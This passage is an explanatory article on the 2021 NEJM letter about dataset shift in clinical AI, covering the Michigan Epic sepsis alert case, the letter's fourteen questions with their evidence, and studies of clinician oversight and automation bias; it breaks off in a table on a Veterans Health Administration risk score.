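# "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence": the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues on why medical AI degrades

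## The letter, the idea of dataset shift, and the sepsis alarm in Michigan

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Samuel Finlayson, Adarsh Subbaswamy and six co-authors, is a letter to the editor about why medical AI systems can stop working well after hospitals start using them. The New England Journal of Medicine published it on July 15, 2021, on pages 283 to 286. The letter has three paragraphs of text, and most of the rest is a table of fourteen questions that a hospital can ask about an AI system it runs. A supplementary appendix gives the sources for the table's examples.

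The eight authors come from medicine, computer science and law. The letter lists Finlayson and Isaac Kohane at Harvard Medical School, Subbaswamy at Johns Hopkins University, and Karandeep Singh, a physician, at the University of Michigan Medical School. It lists John Bowers, Annabel Kupke and Jonathan Zittrain at the law schools of Yale, Boston University and Harvard, respectively, and Suchi Saria, a computer scientist, at Bayesian Health, a New York company that Saria founded to sell clinical AI. Singh heads the Michigan committee that made the decision described in the letter's main example, and Saria's company competes in the same market as the product involved.

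Finlayson and colleagues ask whether clinicians are prepared to recognize the circumstances in which an AI system fails. They call regulatory oversight of clinical AI inconsistent and undeveloped, so much of the job of noticing failures falls to the clinicians who use the systems, some of whom also help to govern them.

Finlayson and colleagues see dataset shift as a major cause of such failures. Most clinical AI systems of the time relied on machine learning, meaning algorithms that extract statistical patterns from the records of past patients and apply them to new patients. In the letter, dataset shift means that such a system underperforms because the data it was developed on do not match the data it encounters in use. Statisticians generally apply the term to any such mismatch, whether or not it harms performance. Their wider usage helpfully separates whether the data changed from whether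 the model got worse, and in the Michigan case the evidence on these two questions is quite different.

### What can shift

Let X stand for everything a model receives about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results, and let Y stand for the outcome it predicts, for instance whether the patient develops sepsis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Under dataset shift, this distribution differs between development and use. It factors in two ways, where the bar reads "given":

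P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward gets older patients, but an 80-year-old with a particular set of readings has the same risk as before. If a model estimated risk correctly for every kind of patient, its estimates would still be correct after the shift. Real models tend to fit best for the kinds of patients their developers had plenty of data on, and can be quite inaccurate for the kinds they had little data on.

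Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, sepsis might become rarer, while patients with sepsis and patients without it each look as they did before.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same readings now indicate a different probability of illness. By Bayes' rule, a change in prevalence also changes P(Y|X). The shift is usually called label shift when prevalence accounts for all of it, and concept shift when the link between the illness and its signs has changed.

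A fall in prevalence can by itself make a test's positive results much less reliable. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity (it comes out positive for 80 of every 100 ill patients) and 90% specificity (it comes out negative for 90 of every 100 healthy ones). Among 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 10%, 80 of the 100 ill patients test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is therefore 80 out of 170, or 47%. If prevalence falls to 2%, 16 of the 20 ill patients test positive, and so do 98 of the 980 healthy ones. The positive predictive value is then 16 out of 114, or 14%, even though the test has not changed. A doctor used to about half of positive results being correct would now find that about six in seven are false.

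The AUROC, one of the most common measures of model quality, would not detect this. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how many patients are in each group, so it does not change under pure label shift.

Finlayson and colleagues don't use this notation. They sort shifts by what changed in the hospital: technology, population and setting, or behavior. This suits their readers, because a nurse can notice a new laboratory assay but can't see a change in P(Y|X). However, one event in a hospital can change several of these probabilities at once, as in their lead example, and the right response depends on which ones changed.

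### April 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and one of the leading causes of death in US hospitals. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes electronic health record software, supplies a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals have installed it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version as a penalized logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's data into a risk score and uses a penalty to keep the weights small. Epic developed it on pooled records from three health care organizations, none of them Michigan's. The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic suggested alerting at a score between 5 and 8, and a Michigan committee chose 6.

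In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to "spurious alerting" caused by changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the Covid-19 pandemic. They add that dataset shift had fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, so the hospital's AI governance committee decommissioned the model.

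These two explanations describe different kinds of shift. A change in demographics appears to be covariate shift, in which the patients differ but a given set of readings carries the same risk as before. A change in what a fever indicates is concept shift. Before the pandemic, an inpatient with a fever, a fast pulse and labored breathing had a fair chance of having a bacterial infection. In April 2020, a virus often caused the same signs. Concept shift is more interesting medically and would be more serious for the model, because its weights would be wrong. Finlayson and colleagues give both explanations without saying how much each contributed, and they report no accuracy figures for either.

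"Decommissioned" was also too strong a word. Four months after the letter, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported that Michigan had "paused" the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalization, following nurses' reports of overalerting. Singh is an author of both the letter and this paper. In a university news article about the paper, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Singh describing the threshold of 6 in the present tense, as something the hospital was still using.

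### What the alert counts can and cannot settle

To check the nurses' impression, Wong and colleagues collected the Epic model's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems (Michigan, NYU Langone, Mass General Brigham and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis). They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, using a score threshold of 6.

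The nurses were right that alerts had increased. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 inpatients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of inpatients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, the daily count was 1,504. The increase was widespread among the larger hospitals but less consistent among the small ones.

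Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Their explanation for the higher share is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed the patients least likely to set off an alarm and left a group that was sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing inpatients had had an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The fall in patient numbers could therefore account for at most somewhat less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and it could not produce any additional alerts. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or ill in a different way.

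If sicker patients really did have a higher risk of sepsis, though, a model working correctly would also have produced more alerts for them. In Piatek's article, Singh gives sicker patients as one reason for the increase and says dataset shift could be another. This explanation is much more cautious than the letter's.

The meaning of "spurious" is also in some doubt here. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* points out that viruses, including the one that causes Covid-19, can also cause sepsis. Whether an alert for a patient with severe Covid-19 was false therefore depends on whether Y is any sepsis or only bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed many of their alert responses for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong response.

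### A weak model before the pandemic

The model had also been doing badly at Michigan all along. In June 2021, a few weeks before the letter came out, a Michigan team that included Singh, with Andrew Wong as first author, reported a test of the model on more than 27,000 patients admitted to the hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model gave alerts for nearly one in five hospitalized patients. Only 12% of alerts were followed by sepsis during the stay, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model gave no alert for two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

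Epic objected that the team had left out the analysis and fine-tuning that a hospital has to do before it deploys the model, as MedCity News reported in *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Wong instead blamed Epic's use of billing codes to decide which past patients counted as septic, which in effect trained the model to pick out people whom a hospital would bill for sepsis. If Wong is right, part of the trouble at Michigan came from a poor choice of target and would have occurred even with a stable patient population.

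Kamran and colleagues later found that much of the model's apparent skill came from data that clinicians generated once they suspected sepsis themselves. They analyzed 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020 and varied the cut-off after which they ignored the model's scores. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded all scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting on a suspicion of sepsis (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

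The period Kamran and colleagues studied includes roughly the first nine months of the pandemic, and their 0.62 is almost the same as the 0.63 from 2018 and 2019. This is at most weak evidence that the model's ranking of patients did not collapse in 2020. Most of the period falls before the pandemic, they did not report the months after March 2020 separately, and a few bad weeks in April would hardly change an average over more than two years.

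Michigan is therefore a better example of governance than of dataset shift as the letter defines it. The mix of patients did change within weeks. Alerts became more frequent, nurses complained, and a committee with the authority to switch the alerts off did so, which was reasonable whether or not the alerts had become less accurate. But the letter's definition requires a loss of performance, and there is no comparison of accuracy before and after to show one. It remains medically plausible that the meaning of a fever had changed. It is also possible that the alarm was already poor, and that staff could tolerate it when it flagged 9% of patients a day but not 21%.

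### Later versions of the model

Findings from one hospital do not carry over easily to the next. In Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Emily Barey of Epic pointed to a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, where septic patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff could see the warning. The trial tested the warning together with a new routine for pharmacists and physicians, so the improvement cannot be credited to the model alone. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A difference in prevalence alone, known as pure label shift, would not change how well the model ranks patients,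 so something else must also have differed between these hospitals. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled the published tests of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with 99.7% on an index of disagreement between results beyond chance.

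Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. The original version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had used the original for live alerts until the changeover, which confirms that Michigan had switched it off only temporarily in 2020.

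The improvement is real, but differences between hospitals remain. To identify 60% of septic patients, Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so the same score means something quite different in the two places even after local tuning. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends partly on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they applied. This is a reason for some caution about the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021, since the two had defined sepsis differently.

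Measured performance depends even more on whether a study evaluates whole hospitalizations or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning at Tufts Medicine in Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they judged each hospitalization by its highest relevant score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked at each hour of the stay whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts experiences, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

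None of this work tested version 2 under conditions like those of spring 2020. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift, a loss of performance over time at one site, and found none, but their study covered less than six months of 2024, with no comparable upheaval. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organizations were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using version 1, the original model.

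## The fourteen questions and the evidence behind them

For each question, the table in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives one or two examples of a change that can cause dataset shift, then advice on recognizing and correcting the problem. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues summarize the research behind the examples, but they misreport two of the papers, one on laboratory tests and one on statins. Much of the research is also indirect, because it tests models on stored records, often from a second hospital, and seldom follows a system in clinical use through a change.

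The last column below follows from the definitions of the three kinds of shift and is not in the letter. It gives only the most typical result.

| Category | What may have changed | Typical kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Data-acquisition devices | Concept |
| Technology | IT practices, such as coding systems | Concept |
| Technology | IT software or infrastructure | Covariate and concept |
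| Population and setting | Patient demographics | Covariate |
| Population and setting | Practice setting | Covariate, often with label |
| Population and setting | Treatments or standard of care | Concept |
| Population and setting | Disease incidence | Label |
| Population and setting | Season | Label, recurring |
| Population and setting | New diseases and other unexpected events | Any or all |
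| Behavior | Clinicians' incentives | Label and concept |
| Behavior | Patient behavior | Covariate and label |
| Behavior | Clinical practice | Concept |
| Behavior | Nomenclature | Concept |
| Behavior | Use of the AI system itself | None at first |

### Technology

New equipment or software changes how a hospital measures and records its patients, while the patients stay the same. In symbols, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) is constant. This usually causes concept shift, even though the disease hasn't changed.

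Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is a simple example. Finlayson and colleagues cite Vaz and colleagues (2019) on the newer high-sensitivity blood tests for it. The older tests were rarely positive unless the patient had had a heart attack, but the newer ones can be positive in various other conditions. A model trained on results from the older tests would diagnose too many heart attacks from the newer ones.

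The letter's other example of a device problem is a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained it on 17,587 images from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. On ordinary test images its AUROC was 0.78. They then built test sets in which the patients with and without fractures were more and more alike. Matching them by age and sex made little difference (0.76). Also matching them by body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered the AUROC to 0.67. Adding hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order lowered it to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

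The model had apparently learned very little about bones. A similar network could identify the scanner from an image almost perfectly, and some scanners handled more fracture patients than others, so knowing the scanner helped predict fractures. It would stop helping if the hospital replaced its machines or sent patients to different ones.

Finlayson and colleagues report that performance fell once the images were matched on scanner model, scanner brand and order date. They leave out the patient characteristics, which accounted for about two fifths of the fall. The two influences are hard to separate because matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the top two scanners. Badgeley and colleagues did not test the effect of a hospital changing scanners. They did repeat the matching on another team's hip-fracture model. It scored 0.99 before and after, though they had fewer details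 to match on. That team had used twice as many images, at a higher resolution, and had first cropped each one to the hip joint. Reliance on the scanner is therefore a risk with this kind of model, but not inevitable.

Changes in IT practices include new coding systems. Ellis and colleagues (2020) used insurance claims from more than 18 million adults to study the US move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes. According to the supplement, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. A model that used the codes would have received different data even though people's health had not suddenly changed.

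New record software can reduce a model's performance more than that. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. In one test, they retrained each model every year on all earlier years' data and tested it on the next year's. When the hospital switched record systems from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008, the AUROC of the worst-affected model fell by 0.29.

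Performance fell because the measurement codes changed. CareVue stored heart rate under code 211, MetaVision stored it under 220045, and other measurements changed codes in the same way. Models trained on the old codes no longer received data under them. Most models did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining. When Nestor and colleagues merged the 181 raw codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, performance fell by only 0.06.

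Finlayson and colleagues say that the switch "subtly" altered how the system recorded measurements. Nestor and colleagues call the changes fundamental, and they are right, since the new system had entirely new tables and variable names. An IT department knows about such a switch months ahead and can prepare for it, but it can't prepare for a subtle, unannounced change.

Subtle changes do happen, however. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. De Vries and colleagues had found it in a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening AI. Partway through the period studied, the mammography machines received a routine software update. The AI was unchanged, but the share of women it would have recalled for more tests roughly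 tripled, from between 8% and 13% a month to between 24% and 39%. The human readers' recall rate barely changed, so little in their own work would have alerted them. Restoring acceptable performance required a separate decision threshold for each software version.

Rotalinti and colleagues classify this as a covariate problem, but the probability of cancer given a particular image had presumably changed too, because the same breast now produced a different image.

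### Population and setting

The letter's next six questions are about which patients a hospital treats and which illnesses they have. The simplest case is a change in demographics. Finlayson and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on white patients may do worse for other groups, citing a dermatology paper by Adamson and Smith (2018). They also point out that a hospital's patient population can change through a merger, such as when an urban hospital acquires rural clinics.

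A new practice setting often involves a change in demographics and much else. One of the supplement's examples is CC-Cruiser, an AI system that diagnoses cataracts in children. Its accuracy was above 98% in a pilot and below 89% in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. The other example is a model that predicts whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis will be under control at the next visit. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues developed it at a university clinic in San Francisco and described it in *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data* (2019). Its AUROC was 0.91 at the clinic and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital in the same city.

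The two clinics differed in many ways. About half of the university patients were white, compared with 12% at the safety-net hospital. The university patients saw a specialist about every 100 days, compared with every 180 at the safety-net hospital, and 63% of them had received biologic drugs, compared with 29%. The clinics also used different record software. We can't tell from only two clinics which of these differences mattered most. The test groups were also small, at 116 and 117 patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

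Norgeot and colleagues also tried to improve on the model using local data. A version trained only on the safety-net hospital's own patients did worse, at 0.62, and adjusting the university model with local data left it at 0.74. They suspected that 125 local patients were too few to learn from. They were still fairly optimistic, because the transferred model did much better than chance in a very different population.

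A model's threshold can also become unsuitable when the model moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography AI, which did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from British screening services. When 12 sites then ran it on 9,266 new cases without acting on its output, the evaluators found a distribution shift and concluded that the threshold needed recalibrating.

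As an example of the effect of new treatments, Finlayson and colleagues write that cholesterol-lowering statins make cardiovascular risk models miscalibrated, so predicted risks no longer match observed rates. In the supplement, they cite *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) and say that statin adoption best explains the problem. Pate and colleagues did find miscalibration, but they tested the statin explanation and rejected it.

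Researchers used the records of 3.86 million people in England. They built a model with the same inputs as QRISK3, a British risk calculator, using data from people who entered the study before 2010, and applied it to those who entered later. The model predicted more cardiovascular disease than occurred, because the disease had become less common even among people with the same risk factors. When they added the calendar date to the model, the average predicted five-year risk fell by 35.7% for women and 33.3% for men.

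They then repeated the comparison with a method that estimates what the risks would have been if nobody had started taking statins during the study. Adding the date still lowered the predicted risk by 33.2% for women and 32.7% for men, but it should have made no difference if statins had caused the whole decline. The share of people who started statins each year, 1% to 2%, was also too small to produce such a large decline. The method assumes that the researchers measured everything that influences both statin use and heart disease, which nobody can verify. Still, their paper is evidence against the letter's example. It shows a real concept shift, but the cause is unknown. Pate and colleagues suggest it could be other drugs or changes in how doctors record disease.

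The supplement adds a trial by Hajek and colleagues (2019), in which e-cigarettes helped smokers quit. A model that predicts who will quit smoking could become inaccurate as e-cigarettes spread.

The letter illustrates changes in disease incidence with a pneumonia detector. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from these two institutions and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

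The score of 0.931 was too high from the start because of a problem in the training data. A network could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough to give an AUROC of 0.861. This shortcut is useless within a single hospital, and the pneumonia model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. So it seems to have done no worse in Indiana than within either of the hospitals it was trained on, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the estimate is imprecise. Indiana's lower rate of pneumonia doesn't explain the lower score there, because pure label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged and Indiana's rate of 1.0% was close to that of the NIH.

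Zech and colleagues confirmed this by controlling the rate of pneumonia in the training sets. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When the rates were very different, the model scored higher on images from the two hospitals but did not improve in Indiana. This finding applies to pooling data from hospitals with different rates of disease and has little to do with changes in incidence at one hospital.

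The questions on seasonality and unexpected events both rely on a 2014 paper by Lazer and colleagues about Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the United States from web searches. According to the supplement, the product depended too much on simple seasonal patterns, came to overestimate flu by a wide margin, and completely missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. It made no predictions about individual patients, but the same problem can arise in a clinic. A cough is more likely to be flu in January than in July, and a model that has learned this will be wrong when an epidemic arrives out of season. A new disease can also change what symptoms mean, as Covid-19 may have done in Michigan.

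### Behavior

Medical records describe what people in a hospital did as well as how ill the patients were. A change in behavior can therefore alter the data, including the recorded outcome, while the patients' health stays the same. Gohil and colleagues (2016) studied sepsis diagnoses before and after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new codes and payment groups. According to the supplement, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and other sepsis doubled almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. This could happen if hospitals had started to apply the label to milder cases. The outcome would then become more common, as in label shift, but the typical patient with a sepsis code would also be less ill, so it wouldn't be pure label shift.

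Patients change their behavior too. The letter's example is the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which news about the actress led many more women to seek genetic testing for breast cancer risk. Jolie had announced preventive surgery after learning of an inherited mutation, though Finlayson and colleagues describe the news as a diagnosis. People who seek testing after such news may have fewer symptoms than earlier patients, so a model developed on the earlier group could overestimate their risk.

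Changes in clinical practice are harder to notice, because a model may depend on habits that nobody thinks of as data. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) analyzed 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see what predicted three-year survival. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85% survived, compared with 91% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. and 93% of those with a low count at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The hour of a test is therefore a clue to how worried the doctor was.

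If the hospital later made an early-morning blood count routine for everyone, the hour would no longer carry this information. A model that relied on the hour would overestimate the risk of many fairly healthy patients.

The supplement gets the main figure from this paper wrong. Finlayson and colleagues write that for up to 86% of tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. The 86% (233 of 272) is actually the share of tests for which simply having an order was associated with survival. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 68% of tests (118 of 174). The mistake is a little surprising, because Kohane is an author of both the paper and the letter, and Badgeley and colleagues had already cited the correct figure. Even 68% is striking and supports the letter's point, but Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models with one kind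 of test at a time, so a model with hundreds of inputs might depend on timing much less.

The letter's other example of clinical practice is the ink that doctors use to mark skin before surgery. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial melanoma detector on images of the same lesions before and after marking. According to the supplement, its specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking. Such a system might behave quite differently for dermatologists, family doctors and patients, who mark lesions at different rates.

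A change in nomenclature redefines the outcome. In 2013 the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, merged autism, Asperger syndrome and related conditions into a single autism spectrum disorder, so the same notes about a child could lead to a different diagnosis. The supplement cites Halfon and Kuo (2013) on the consequences. For sepsis, it cites Saria and Henry (2020) on the many competing definitions. In the later comparison by Dutta and colleagues, one set of scores produced three different AUROCs under three definitions.

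The last question is whether the AI system has changed its users' behavior. The letter's example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped radiologists. However, Finlayson and colleagues cite Lehman and colleagues (2015) and Alberdi and colleagues (2004) as evidence that radiologists did worse with it, and attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite one's own contrary evidence.

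This is a real danger, but it does not fit the letter's definition of dataset shift very well. A radiologist who trusts the software too much may miss more cancers, but the mammograms it analyzes do not change, and it can be as accurate as it was in testing. A shift occurs only once the users' response affects the data. For example, a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis. The record then shows a patient who had the warning signs but stayed well, and a model retrained on many such records would learn that the signs are harmless.

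### Overlap and omissions

Finlayson and colleagues say their list is not meant to be exhaustive. For instance, it has no question about changes to the model itself, such as a new version or a new alert threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues count a changed threshold as a cause of drift, although it involves no mismatch in the data.

The questions also overlap a good deal. The arthritis model's move to a safety-net hospital would prompt a "yes" to at least four of them: demographics, practice setting, treatments and record software. Sepsis coding comes up under both incentives and nomenclature, because payment rules and clinical criteria both affect who counts as septic. The hip-fracture and pneumonia models are in different categories, though both treated signs of where an image came from as signs of disease. The pandemic in Michigan was also relevant to several questions.

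The overlap between questions doesn't make problems harder to notice and may even help, since a committee that misses a change under one question can catch it under another. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy. For example, the intensive-care model and the arthritis model both encountered unfamiliar record software. Matching the old codes to the new ones repaired most of the damage to the intensive-care model, but retraining the arthritis model on local patients did not help.

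## Noticing and correcting a shift: the advice and how it has fared

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* divides the work between clinicians and the AI governance committee. Clinicians should notice when a model's predictions differ from their own judgment, often ask whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed, and report anything that seems wrong. The committee has to make reporting easy and tell whoever reported a problem what came of it. Before a model goes live in a new setting, the committee should consider running it with the output hidden from clinicians. Once the model is in use, the committee monitors its accuracy and calibration (whether predicted risks match observed rates).

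The remedies in the letter's table vary less than the questions do. Retraining the model on newer or broader data appears in some form for all fourteen entries. Recalibration, which adjusts only the model's risk estimates, appears only for changes in disease incidence and changes in behavior caused by the AI system itself. Finlayson and colleagues suggest switching a model off only after new diseases and other unexpected events, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

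### Whether clinicians notice

Several commentators have since argued that hospitals should not count on clinicians to catch AI errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, call human watchfulness unreliable and suggest ways to design systems to support it. Disagreeing with a model also takes time and carries some risk, even for a doctor who has noticed the problem. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient, and liability if the tool turns out to be right.

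These objections mainly concern having a clinician approve every output. The letter's advice is easier to follow, because a doctor who misses most of a model's errors can still report the few that stand out, and a committee can combine reports from many doctors. But both kinds of oversight require clinicians to form their own judgment, and experiments suggest that wrong advice from a machine often displaces it.

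One of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is a randomized trial from Pakistan. NEJM AI published it in May 2026, according to Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

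Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, the effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study that did have such a baseline. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided level.

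*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to dataset shift, because the advice was good at first and then got worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

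In both experiments, errors were far more frequent than a hospital would normally tolerate. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, though frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, and AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, warns that clinicians become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong.

In fairness to the letter, it asks for "sound technical oversight" as well as vigilant clinicians, so it never makes clinicians the only safeguard. Human oversight also worked in Michigan, where nurses complained about the alerts and the hospital paused them within weeks, but conditions there were favorable. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things clinicians need if their oversight is to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to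 intervene. The Michigan nurses needed little knowledge of the model to see that it was alerting too often, and they had a committee that could act.

They were also complaining about a kind of failure that is hard to miss. Nurses see every unnecessary alert, but they see nothing when the model overlooks a patient. In 2018 and 2019 the same model had given no alert for two thirds of Michigan's septic patients, and only a study of the records revealed this. The problem with the mammography software update described earlier was also hard to notice. Clinicians will probably report floods of alerts and absurd predictions, but they are unlikely to notice missed cases or a gradual decline in a model that was often wrong to begin with.

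### A decline that accuracy did not show

The performance of a risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) declined in this quiet way. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the Care Assessment Needs score, a logistic regression that estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA trained it on 2016 data and calculates it for more than five million primary care patients. Kolla and colleagues applied the original weights to records from each December between 2016 and 2020 and checked what happened to the patients by the following March, for a total of 27.8 million observations.

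Kolla and colleagues counted a veteran as flagged if the score was in the top tenth. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that this period added 18,288 false positives, on top of more than 450,000 a year at the start. A doctor with 50 flagged patients would have seen about seven hospitalized or dead within 90 days, compared with nine before, a difference too small to notice from the clinic.

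Overall accuracy, the share of all veterans the score classified correctly, would not have revealed the decline either. The yearly figures, converted here to counts per 10,000 veterans, show why.

| Score date | Flagged, had outcome | Flagged, no outcome | Not flagged, had outcome | Not flagged, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 182 | 817 | 194 | 8,805 |
| December 2020 | 142 | 857 | 154 | 8,845 |

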